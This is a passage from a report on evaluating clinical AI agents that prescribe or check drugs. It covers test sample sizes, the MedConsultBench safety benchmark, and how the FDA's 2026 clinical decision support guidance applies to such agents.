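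A test like this would need only about 430 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy, if each system got different questions. Giving both systems the same questions would usually reduce that number. A team with no stake in any of the systems should run the test and keep the questions private until it is over.

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models using cases and rules that don't come from the output of an agent's own tools. It builds simulated patients from 35,792 real online consultations, with clinicians reviewing the material. A rule-based checker then examines each proposed treatment for contraindications, severe interactions and gross dosing errors, using rules from labels, guidelines and prescription data. The 19 models tested often reached the right diagnosis but proposed an unsafe combination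 of drugs, which a test that scored only the diagnosis would have missed. The rules could still contain errors, and the consultations come from online care, where patients often have no test results.

### What the FDA expects software to show

US law gives developers a reason to show their sources. Since 2016, it has exempted software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

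The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It is guidance and isn't binding, so developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways. Software that fails the condition isn't illegal either, but it counts as a device and comes under FDA oversight. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the developer provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
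- the information that the software needs as input, and its required quality
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything missing or unexpected in the data

The FDA also expects the software to identify its sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline. An agent that cites only "DrugBank" would not meet this expectation, because the doctor couldn't tell whether the data came from a current release or an old one. The agency also warns against giving the user too much detail and suggests showing the most important information first.

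Many drug lookups could qualify for the exemption. The FDA's examples include software that warns of interactions based on current labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, and software that warns against giving a non-selective beta-blocker to a patient with asthma. The beta-blocker warning would have caught ATHENA-R1's recommendation of carvedilol. One example that doesn't qualify is a tool that ranks depression treatments from a database of studies. It doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best fit the patient or show the label's warnings. An agent that recommends a drug based on a path through Hetionet would have similar trouble qualifying, because a list of edges gives the doctor little to review.

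DrugClaw's evidence list would help a doctor find the relevant section of a label, but the FDA also recommends that the developer explain how the agent chooses its evidence and report how well it performs in clinical studies. Software that makes recommendations to patients can't use this exemption.

The FDA considers that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry. The FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the agency moved this point from the third condition to the fourth in the latest revision. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions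 are time-critical. It also lists AI among the subjects that the guidance doesn't address, although the guidance does name AI as one of the methods that a developer should describe. The developer of an agent that checks antibiotics in an emergency department therefore can't be sure whether showing the label is enough.
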